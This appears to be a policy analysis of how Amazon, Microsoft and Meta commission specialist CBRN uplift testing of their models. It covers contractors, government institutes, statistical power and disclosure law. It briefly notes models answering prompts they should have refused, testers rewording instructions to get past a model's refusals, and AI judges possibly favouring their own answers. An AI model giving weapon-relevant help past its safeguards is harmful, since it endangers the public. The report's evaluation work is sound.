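| Measure (0–10) | Nova Premier | Open-source model | Concern level, cautious | Concern level, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6 | 8 |
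| Completeness | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| Hazard if made public | 4.2 | 3.4 | 6 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because the prompts and markers differed. If Nemesys used similar wording for Amazon, the scores mean roughly what they did in the pilot. On the pilot's scale, an accuracy score of 8 means the answer has only minor errors. A completeness score of 6 means it includes most of the steps, but someone would have to add several more. A hazard score of 4 means it has a small chance of helping a talented attacker with some part of a plan.

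An average can hide the answers that matter most. The open-source model averaged only 3.4 for hazard, yet 10% of its answers reached the cautious level on all three measures at once, and 1% reached the tolerant level. Nova Premier's average of 4.2 also mixes two kinds of prompt. Suppose its 34 answers to the less worrying prompts averaged 2. The 44 answers it should not have given would then average:

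(78 × 4.2 − 34 × 2) ÷ 44 ≈ 5.9

That is almost at the cautious level. Amazon could have settled the matter without revealing any prompts by publishing either the two averages separately or the number of answers that scored high on everything.

### Why this did not measure uplift

In the Nova Premier exercise, specialists read the model's answers, but nobody tried to use them, and the exercise tested no participants with or without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues say current safety testing relies too heavily on methods such as this kind of third-party annotation, and they want studies of human users to take priority. Amazon's report mentions uplift studies in its summary but describes none in its CBRN section.

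Nemesys defines uplift as how far a model outperforms another source of information, such as a search engine. To assess this without a control arm, it tried candidate prompts for its bacterial benchmark with ordinary search tools and kept those that search could not easily answer. A model that answers these prompts well therefore provides something that search did not. Amazon's report calls the 120 prompts "uplift indicator" prompts, which suggests that Nemesys chose them in a similar way, although the report does not describe how they were chosen.

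This method takes little specialist time to find worrying questions. If three specialists each read 120 responses at ten minutes per response, the work takes 60 hours in total. But a prompt can count as hard to search for merely because finding the answer would take several hours, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The method also assumes that users ask the right question, notice wrong answers and can carry out the advice.

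### Whether "safe to release" followed

According to Krishna and colleagues, Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely displayed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the CBRN threshold for biological threats. Nemesys considered its analysis limited and exploratory. Amazon concluded that the model was safe for public release and said its external reviewers agreed.

The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Nemesys found that Nova Premier met a necessary but not sufficient condition for crossing the threshold, which removes one reason for thinking the model was below it. To show that the model was below the threshold, Amazon needed evidence that some other necessary condition was not met.

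The accuracy scores suggest that the answers were close to the expert level in Amazon's threshold. The exercise gave only indirect evidence about uplift, and none about whether a non-expert would reliably succeed.

The completeness score is the best evidence for Amazon's conclusion, because someone following an answer with several steps missing would probably fail. But the threshold concerns interactive instruction, where a user who notices a gap can ask about it. The specialists apparently scored single responses, so the scores do not show whether a second question would have produced the missing steps.

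A more favourable reading is that Nemesys considered everything it saw and judged it to be below the threshold. That would support Amazon's conclusion about biology, but only as far as a limited exploratory analysis can. It would not support a conclusion about the whole CBRN category, because none of the 120 prompts came from the chemical, radiological or nuclear fields. For those fields, the report gives only benchmark scores, mainly from multiple-choice chemistry questions.

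Amazon could also have argued that its safeguards made the release safe even if the model was capable, and its report does credit refusals, filters and monitoring. But in the same exercise, the model answered 61% of the prompts it should definitely have refused, which is poor support for relying on refusals.

The release decision may still have been right. In the Active Site trial, novices using stronger models than Nova Premier rarely completed the core laboratory tasks, so Nova Premier probably would not have let a non-expert "reliably produce" a weapon. But those results came out seven months after Amazon's report, so Amazon did not have them when it declared the model safe.

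It is also unclear which conclusions Nemesys agreed with. Amazon describes it as an independent auditor that reviewed test sets, scoring rubrics and notes to verify Amazon's internal findings. But Nemesys ran the human evaluation in biology itself, so it had no separate internal finding to verify, and no outside party checked its work. The only conclusion Amazon attributes specifically to Nemesys is the one about a necessary capability, which is not a recommendation to release.

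### The larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon promised more rigorous studies for later models, and the next one was far larger. Nemesys tested Nova 2.0 Lite in an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, which Krishna and colleagues call independent. The study found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but gave people "a meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans.

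Amazon responded by expanding its safety filters and monitoring for radiological topics, which is the clearest sign that the contractor's work affected a product. The study is also more credible because Amazon published a finding it could have left out. But Amazon does not report testing people again with the new filters, so the size of the remaining uplift is unknown.

The published account of the study is one paragraph long. It leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

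- how many people worked with the model and how many without it
- whether they were novices, scientists or a mixture
- how long they had, and what other tools they could use
- whether the model's safeguards were on
- how large any of the differences were, and how uncertain

The methods paper that Amazon staff wrote with Nemesys provides some of this, including the rule that material uplift must be statistically significant and at least 10% of a measure's range. In its report on the model, Amazon does not explain how its own terms relate to that rule. If the "meaningful" radiological uplift met the rule, the model gave material uplift in one domain, and Amazon must have relied on another part of the threshold, such as reliable production, to conclude that the model was below it. If it did not, "meaningful" describes something smaller than "material". Only the second reading fits the report's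 closing claim that the model does not enable material uplift for weaponisation.

The missing group sizes matter because 800 people can be many or few. With 400 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If each person instead worked on only one of the four kinds of weapon, there would be about 100 people per group, and the smallest detectable difference would double:

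2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.4

If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the study could detect a difference of about 5 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The methods paper treats a 10-point difference as material, so a study divided four ways would miss an effect of that size one time in five. Dividing the participants again by expertise would make misses more frequent. "Below the threshold" could therefore mean that the researchers measured a small effect precisely or that they could not measure the effect well.

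Amazon also takes the biological, chemical and nuclear results as confirmation that its existing safety systems work. The model might have failed to help because it refused, because it knew too little or because the task was too hard for every participant. To show that the safeguards were the reason, Nemesys would have had to compare participants using the model with and without them. If the safeguards were on throughout, the study tested the product Amazon planned to sell, and someone who bypassed them might get much more help.

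Amazon could have disclosed more about Nemesys's work, as it did for its other outside reviewer, METR. The Lite report prints METR's assessment of automated AI research in METR's own words, including what evidence METR relied on, but only paraphrases Nemesys. Nemesys could have described the design, the confidence intervals and its reservations in a short statement without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.

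### What the benchmarks add

Amazon's staff ran the same biology benchmarks on three Nova models. The models scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions, but the tests closer to laboratory work separated them more clearly:

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

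Nearly all of the improvement came with Nova Premier, whose human evaluation consisted of three specialists reading its answers. Nova 2.0 Lite, the model tested in the study with nearly 800 people, was barely better than Nova Premier at these tasks. The larger study therefore offers some reassurance, after the fact, about Nova Premier's biological risk, to the extent that benchmark scores and similar safeguards make the two models comparable.

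The virology result deserved more attention in July 2025. Nova Premier's report omitted the test, although SecureBio had finished it earlier that year. Amazon did not publish the model's score, which is above the virologists' average, until the January 2026 report. That score would have been a reason to run a trial with people before declaring Nova Premier safe.

Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available. Amazon describes Nova 2 as a family of four models, but the reports on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite may be the only two it has published under its framework. Amazon extends the Lite findings to Nova Act, a service for building AI agents that operate websites, because Nova Act runs on a customised version of Lite. Customising a model can change its knowledge and which requests it refuses, but the report does not say whether Nemesys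 tested the customised version.

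## How Microsoft uses specialist firms, government institutes and partner labs

In its June 2026 technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI says that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations "are out of scope for this release", and gives no reason in that sentence. Such evaluations include the kind of study Amazon hired a contractor to do on whether its models could help someone make a weapon.

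Microsoft has published a procedure for deciding which models need such tests. It also pays outside specialists, has agreements with two government institutes, and offers models from OpenAI, which runs its own biological tests. None of this seems to have produced a published result on what MAI-Thinking-1 could help someone do in biology.

### Whether Microsoft's framework covered the model

The current *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, has two stages. In the first, Microsoft runs general benchmarks on skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, several times before release and at least every six months afterwards. Only a model with "frontier capabilities" moves to the second stage, where evaluators test directly whether it can help with weapons and assign one of the four risk levels.

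In the second stage, evaluators have to bring out the model's best performance, for instance by training it further on the task or connecting it to tools. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already get, including from models that anyone can download. MAI-Thinking-1 did not go through this stage, so Microsoft has no CBRN rating for it.

Microsoft's first stage includes any model covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and the Californian and New York acts, so whether the model had to enter it depends on those laws. They rely largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the threshold in the two American laws is 10²⁶.

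Microsoft AI published enough to make an estimate. The model uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practised tasks for rewards. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴

That is 70% of the EU figure and 7% of the American one. Reinforcement learning would have to add about 43% to the total to reach the EU figure. Microsoft AI ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and trained three specialist versions of the model, so the total may be close to the EU figure. The most likely explanation for the missing tests is that the model was a little too small for the framework to apply, or that it entered the framework's first stage and its general scores did not trigger the second.

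Microsoft has promised to publish the risk classification of models it assesses under the framework. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, which the company updated when the public preview opened on 12 August 2026, gives no such classification. It describes safety as a balance between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones.

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model knows about biology. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite is far from the frontier but scores above the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. Microsoft AI considers MAI-Thinking-1 competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks, and gave science extra weight in the later part of its training. Those facts justified running the standard biology question sets, which an engineer can do without a biologist. Microsoft says it has added open-source benchmarks to an internal testing platform,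 including some that measure capabilities for biology research, so it already had suitable tools.

The omission matters less while people can use the model only through Microsoft's servers, because the company can add filters or withdraw access. But The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft has decided to license its models' weights to customers who want to customise them. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even by accident. If Microsoft licenses MAI-Thinking-1 this way, the model's refusal scores will be a poor guide to what a customer's version would do, and Microsoft will need to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

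### Eighteen outside organisations, mostly unnamed

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red-teaming over the previous year. It also worked with eight firms and government research institutes with deep expertise in severe risks, "including biological, chemical, and cyber weapons". Microsoft counts the two groups separately, which suggests it does not regard general red-teamers as a substitute for specialists.

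Microsoft does not name the firms. It also does not say how many of the eight organisations work on biology or chemistry rather than cybersecurity, which models they tested or what they found. An outsider therefore cannot tell from Microsoft's account whether a virologist has read any of its models' answers. Amazon gave few details of its contractor's work, but it named the company, Nemesys Insights, and the model the company tested.

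Some of this secrecy is understandable, because a detailed result could show an attacker where a model is most useful, and a small firm may not want attention. Neither reason applies to the number of specialists, their fields, the models they tested or the overall risk level. SecureBio, which tests models for OpenAI, publishes reports under its own name. In its framework, Microsoft also commits to disclosing, where applicable, how far and in what way qualified third parties took part, and a count alone barely meets that commitment.

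The outside work on MAI-Thinking-1 is better documented. Microsoft AI says Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model independently of Microsoft AI's own staff. They concentrated on automated attacks, coding and cyber misuse, mental health, and languages other than English. They found weaknesses in some less widely used languages, and Microsoft AI retrained the model to reduce them. This was useful work on safeguards, but none of the four areas was biology or chemistry. Microsoft later listed the model's main risks as harmful content, cyber misuse and the risks of AI agents.

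Yet outsiders often raise CBRN risks with Microsoft. Its Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. CBRN risks were among the three most frequent subjects. Someone has to decide whether each of these reports shows a dangerous answer or only an alarming one. Unless Microsoft has specialists for that job, its staff may be judging the reports by how alarming they sound. Any such specialists could also examine new models before release.

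Microsoft also funds 18 university laboratories on six continents through its External Red Team Alliance, launched in 2026. It hopes researchers like these will help with red-teaming that needs special expertise. The laboratories can spend the money as they choose, which protects their independence but means Microsoft can't count on any of them to run a biology test when a release is due.

### The agreements with two governments

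In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the two bodies test their models before release. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with.

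She is right about classified knowledge, which a company cannot get simply by hiring people. But much of the testing in biology doesn't require it. SecureBio's virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic recruited PhD biologists through ordinary hiring firms. CAISI had SecureBio build Predictive Bio-Bench, so one of Microsoft's two government partners gets some of its biology expertise from a non-profit that companies can also approach.

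CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency whose work includes developing reference materials for checking DNA sequencing. CAISI's own strength is therefore measurement, but it can turn to other parts of the government for knowledge of weapons. In November 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a task force that included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The energy department's laboratories include Los Alamos, where the proinsulin pilot took place.

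The British institute has its own team for chemistry and biology, and has published more about its findings. In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said the best models scored up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, and up to 90% above experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for producing a virus from its genetic material if they had a model as well as the internet.

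The last result comes closest to measuring uplift, and it agrees with the planning trials of 2026. But the ratio does not show how many people succeeded, and it concerns written protocols. The novices in Active Site's trial had access to models from the same year, and their laboratory results were much less impressive.

An institute can probably help a company like Microsoft most by comparing models from several developers. It can put the same unpublished questions to each model and report whether a new one goes beyond those already available. Microsoft's framework calls for that judgement in the second stage, and a company with access only to its own unreleased models would struggle to make it. An institute can also test the model's safeguards, using people who know which requests would matter.

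The British institute does not certify models as safe and cannot decide whether Microsoft releases them. Under Microsoft's framework, the company's executives make that decision. They must also decide what "meaningful uplift" means, because a score on a government test does not define it. If the institute and the company keep the results private, outsiders still have nothing to check.

The agreements cover testing for national security risks, which could easily include biological ones, but the published descriptions don't mention biology. ITPro describes joint work with CAISI on finding unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, and work with the British institute on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. In its own summary, Microsoft highlights cybersecurity, reliability and attacks on AI agents. The agreements are therefore not evidence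 that anyone has tested a Microsoft model for biological risks.

The technical report came out about a month after the announcement, which left little time for outside testing, but the public preview did not open until 14 weeks after the announcement. An institute or a specialist firm could have done a brief assessment of MAI-Thinking-1 before that wider release. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and found a serious weakness.

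### Whose tests cover OpenAI's models

Many of Microsoft's products run on models from other companies, especially OpenAI. Even a product built around one of Microsoft's own models may also use another company's. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash but still depends on OpenAI* describes a security system in which the Microsoft model handles 90% of tasks and passes the hardest ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

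To assess the biological risk of such models, Microsoft relies mainly on testing by OpenAI and its outside assessors. Microsoft's framework covers models it develops, and applies to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is nearly half the compute used to train MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning.

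A much smaller amount of training could change what a model knows about viruses. Suppose Microsoft fine-tuned a model with 200 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of virology papers. By the same rule of thumb, this would take:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹

That is less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. A compute limit is easy to apply and catches large changes, but a biologist who looked at the list of training documents would judge better whether this change needed a new test.

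If Microsoft offers the model unchanged, OpenAI's evidence about its capabilities should still hold, because the weights are the same. OpenAI's evidence about safeguards carries over less well, because those safeguards include filters that are separate from the model. Without the filters, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused very few of SecureBio's requests about DNA orders. If Microsoft runs a model on its own servers with its own filters, it has to test that combination itself.

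Generalists can do most of the testing if a specialist supplies the dangerous requests, and Microsoft is well equipped for the generalists' share. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, and its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

Added tools can make even the capability evidence out of date. Microsoft Discovery, a platform where AI agents help with research, supports projects in several fields, including biomedicine. A model that can search the literature and run scientific software may do better at a biological task than the same model did in its developer's tests. Someone has to check whether those tests included comparable tools, and repeat them if they did not.

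OpenAI's and Microsoft's risk levels do not match either. OpenAI uses "High" for meaningful help to novices with known threats. Microsoft could rate the same help "High" or "Critical", depending on how much training the person has. Microsoft therefore cannot reuse OpenAI's rating. A specialist would have to read OpenAI's evidence and judge how much training the people described in it have.

None of this evidence helps with Microsoft's own models. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation (training a model on another model's output). Microsoft presents this as an advantage because it gives the company more control, but it also means that no partner has already tested the model for biological risk. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft is now developing a general-purpose frontier model. Such a model would probably exceed the EU's compute figure and fall under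 Microsoft's framework. If it did well on the general benchmarks, Microsoft would itself have to supply the evidence on biological risk that it has been getting from OpenAI.

### Whether the expertise was missing or not assigned

Microsoft can recruit many specialists when a product needs them. Before it launched Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' health, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Clinical experts also helped design the automated tests. One risk the team planned for was that a user might mention a sore calf but leave out a recent long-haul flight, a detail that could change the advice and that a general red-teamer might well not know to look for.

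Doctors are much easier to find than people who understand biological weapons. There are millions of them, they need no security clearance, and they can judge a health answer from their everyday work. So the comparison does not show that Microsoft could have assembled 250 virologists. But a first examination needs only a few people, such as the three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio. Microsoft AI was also already paying evaluators, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, to compare MAI-Thinking-1 with its rivals on 1,276 everyday tasks.

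Microsoft had some of the relevant knowledge in-house. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, its chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They found that the software DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders could miss versions of known toxins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The whole study took place on computers, and the team restricted access to the sensitive data.

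These researchers could have helped Microsoft AI choose scenarios, find suitable outside specialists and interpret the answers. They knew how biology can be misused, had contacts among DNA manufacturers and biosecurity organisations, and had dealt with results too hazardous to publish in full. But they could not have replaced a virologist or a bench practitioner, because knowing how to redesign a protein is not enough to judge whether a novice could follow a cell-culture protocol.

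Microsoft treated cybersecurity differently. In July 2026 it released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model from the MAI-Thinking-1 line. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, the company restricts access and requires extra approval because advanced cyber skills can help attackers as well as defenders. Microsoft sells security products, so like Amazon it has a business reason to employ cybersecurity specialists, but not specialists in the misuse of biological viruses.

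For the simpler tests, lack of expertise is a weak explanation. Microsoft had biology benchmarks on its own platform, biosecurity researchers on its staff and specialist organisations under contract. It seems more likely that nobody was assigned to test this model, perhaps because it fell below the framework's threshold for doing so. Someone may also have tested it after June without publishing the result. Lack of expertise is a stronger explanation for the absence of a controlled trial with experts, which could require more than a hundred PhD-level biologists. No company has yet published a trial on that scale.

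## Whether outside specialists can replace in-house staff

Outside specialists can replace most of an in-house testing team but not all of it. A company can pay outsiders to write, run and mark biological and chemical tests, but it still has to decide what to ask them, give them a suitable version of the model, interpret their findings and decide whether to release the model. If nobody inside the company knows the science, it cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

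Of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, Meta has described the clearest mixture of the two.

### Who tested Meta's Muse Spark

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, runs on a model called Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, names four outside organisations that helped with the chemical and biological work: Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio. Meta also has its own safety experts on chemical and biological risks, but does not say how many it has or what training they have.

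The most demanding tests were 44 tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop attackers. Fifteen concerned chemical weapons, 16 concerned biological weapons, and 13 concerned practical matters such as planning. The two sides divided the work as follows:

| Job | Meta's staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Chemical and biological safety experts | Faculty's security specialists and individual consultants |
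| Writing the marking rubrics | None named | The specialists who designed each task |
| Running the tests | Meta, on an isolated computer cluster | None named |
| Marking | Meta, using an AI judge | None named |
| Reviewing a sample of tasks and answers | None named | A separate group of consultants |
| Deciding on release | Two executives | None |

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training. Meta called a task "possibly enabling" if the model's answers averaged at least half the available points. The model reached that level on 10 of the chemical tasks, 8 of the biological ones and 12 of the practical ones. The separate group of consultants agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta therefore treated the model as high risk and released it only after adding safeguards. None of the tests Meta lists was an uplift trial with people.

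Meta had published far less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 for anyone to download. The model card, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions early work with subject-matter experts in critical risk areas. Meta also said it had tested whether Llama 4 could make attackers more capable. It gave no results, number of participants or description of a control group for that testing, though some have taken it for a novice uplift trial.

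Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Llama 4 zero both for disclosing who had evaluated the model before release and for disclosing which parties Meta had paid to assess its risks. A company can earn the second point by publishing only the number and type of its contractors, or by stating that it had none. Meta did neither, and it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

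The Muse Spark report was a large improvement, but Meta's later reports are less detailed. Meta's June report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer, names the same four organisations. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, mentions experienced consultants but does not name them. Neither report gives new results for the 44 tasks. Meta does not seem to have published a comparable report on Muse Wonder, the stronger model it introduced in October.

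### What the company still has to judge

Contractors usually examine only what they are hired to examine, so someone at the company has to notice any gaps in the assignment before the work starts. For Nova Premier, for example, Amazon's contractor examined only biology, but Amazon drew a conclusion about all CBRN weapons.

The buyer also has to know which tests are worth buying. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative about real risk than WMDP, which resembles a textbook quiz. Both produce a percentage score, so a manager with no biology training could easily choose the less useful one. Meta similarly argues that non-experts may not recognise every harmful agent or procedure, and that a refusal test that leaves some out can create false confidence.

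Even a company with specialists can leave a question about risk unanswered. In April, Meta postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, saying a future deployment would trigger it. It also said that the model's skill with biological design software would matter most where the model could use such software directly, for example through an API, which lets developers build on the model. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 through an API. It kept its high-risk finding for known weapons but published no separate finding on new ones. Meta may have done the assessment privately. If it did not, an in-house biologist who followed the product's plans would have had reason to raise the matter, but a contractor hired to rerun the existing tests would not.

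Outside testers need one version of a model to find out what it can do and another to find out whether its safeguards work. SecureBio had access to unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its external biology filter but left the model's trained refusals in place, so SecureBio could not measure the model's full knowledge or how reliably the finished product would refuse.

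Meta used a version without refusal training for its most sensitive capability tests, and the complete product for its refusal tests. This is the right division, but even without refusal training the model refused some of the 44 tasks, so Meta changed its instructions to get more answers. Meta noticed no loss of quality, but only a specialist who compared answers obtained in different ways could be confident of that. The model also had no internet access or other tools during these tasks, so Meta regards the scores as a lower bound.

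The specialists who worked on Meta's tasks disagreed considerably about which mistakes would make an attacker's plan fail. Meta had a list of such mistakes for each task, but because of the disagreement it reported only the points.

Point scores alone can be misleading. The biologists who used Mythos Preview in Anthropic's trial had an average score that would count as "possibly enabling" on Meta's scale, though every protocol they wrote contained a fatal mistake. Hiring more outside specialists might only have added more opinions about which mistakes are fatal. Someone at Meta had to decide whose opinion to accept, or whether the scores meant anything without the list of fatal mistakes.

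Meta used an open-weight model to judge every answer, including that model's own. That model scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on the biological tasks, with 9 of 16 against 8. AI judges may give higher marks to answers that resemble their own. A biologist could check for this by marking a sample from both models without knowing which wrote which, but Meta's consultants reviewed only Muse Spark's answers.

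Spotting some problems takes no knowledge of biology, but it does take someone who is responsible for the results over time. In April, Meta reported an average score of 46.2 for Muse Spark on a test of biological design software. In July, it reported 39.2 for the same model on what it described as the same test, and 55.2 for Muse Spark 1.1. The improvement is therefore either 9 or 16 points, depending on which earlier score is used. Meta may have rerun the test or changed the scoring, but it does not explain the difference.

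Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model for release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework lists fields whose experts might join a risk assessment, including engineering, product management, security, law and policy. The list does not include biology or chemistry, although Meta consults specialists in both when it models threats.

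The two executives need not be biologists, but they need someone who can explain why one alarming answer would fail in a laboratory and another would work, and who can say so when the launch date is close. Without that person, they could dismiss a real warning or delay a harmless model, and would have no good way to tell which mistake they were making. An outside specialist could explain some of this, but would often not know about the company's filters, user monitoring or product plans.

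### Why outsiders are still worth having

In-house specialists work for a company that wants to release its model. They may own shares in the company, and their colleagues may have spent a year building the model. An outside organisation with several clients depends less on any one of them, so it can more easily give a client bad news.

Sharing specialists also makes sense when there are few of them. Suppose a company releases four major models a year and needs a weapons chemist for two weeks on each, or eight weeks in total. Six companies with the same needs could keep one chemist busy for 48 weeks, nearly a full working year, and the chemist would learn from every model. If each company hired its own, they would need six chemists, who would spend most of their time on other work.

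Outsiders can make comparisons that a developer cannot. Meta did not run its 44 tasks on rivals' closed models because the material was too sensitive to send to them, so it used three open-weight models for comparison. The government institutes that test several companies' models are better placed to include closed models in the comparison.

Some knowledge is also off limits to most companies. Meta accepts that modelling certain catastrophic risks will have to involve government officials. Microsoft gives the same reason for its agreements with the American and British institutes.

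### How payment and contracts can weaken outside testing

The tested company usually pays for the test, which could bias the results even if every tester is honest and feels no pressure. Suppose three firms differ in how severely they judge the same answers, and the company keeps rehiring the most lenient. If severity follows a normal distribution, the most lenient of the three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations more lenient than a typical firm. A shared fund that chose the testers would stop the company from selecting them, though companies that paid into it might still want to influence the choice.

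Contracts can also be too narrow. The three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 each spent about seven hours on it. In a week's work, SecureBio did not systematically test whether people could get round the safeguards, and it said it was uncertain how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user. A company could quote such an assessment as though it covered more, particularly if outsiders could not read the original.

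Control over publication therefore matters as much as payment. Stanford CRFM asks developers to disclose who decides whether to publish the results, whether the company can change them and what payments were made. Meta has named its contractors for Muse Spark but has not published these terms. It promises in its own framework to describe the time and resources spent on evaluations and the access given to outside evaluators, but the April report does not state how many hours the four organisations spent on the chemical and biological work or what access each one had.

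These objections favour giving outside specialists longer access, a wider brief and a right to publish. They do not justify doing everything in-house, because the company also pays its own staff and has even more control over what they publish. A reasonable arrangement would be to employ a few permanent specialists, including a chemist and a biologist with recent bench experience, who commission outside work and can challenge it. They would also need a way to raise concerns with someone above the people responsible for the launch.

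Companies' frameworks offer little assurance on that last point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, but the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

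The scores reflect written commitments, so a company's practices could be better than its score suggests. Meta has since given its Director of Alignment and Risk responsibility for risk assessments. But the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, so the role is not independent of the executive who oversees the whole process.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Two companies have recently tried to give outsiders employee-level access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

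OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal if it lasted past the model's release.

These arrangements deal with short access and control over publication better than an ordinary contract does. An evaluator inside the company can see which tests the company dropped, which version it tested and how its executives responded to a warning, while a contractor who receives a model for a week sees almost none of this.

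None of the four organisations specialises in biology or chemistry. METR mainly studies how well AI can work on its own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand models' behaviour and inner workings. METR has some connection with biological testing, since it published Luca Righetti's essay on laboratory trials, but it is not clear whether any of its six staff at Anthropic has worked in a laboratory. They could find out whether Anthropic had ignored a virologist's warning, but they would need a virologist to judge whether the warning was right.

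SecureBio has biologists, but it is not one of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI and has had only weeks with each model before launch. Adding one or two biologists to an embedded team would be a simple improvement.

### What the law requires of evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closest to requiring both kinds of specialist. Signatories' evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field. A virologist would have the necessary knowledge of biology, but a computer scientist who has only run biology benchmarks probably would not.

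Signatories must use qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to their own. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the company cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. The second exception could matter for chemical weapons, because so few people have the relevant experience. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, likewise has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and independent external assessors.

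Amazon and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

American state law is much less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much those third parties were involved. It does not set qualifications for these evaluators or require them to be independent. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on companies' own published frameworks.

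SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. For example, Meta promises in several places to involve outside experts "where appropriate", and Meta decides when that is.
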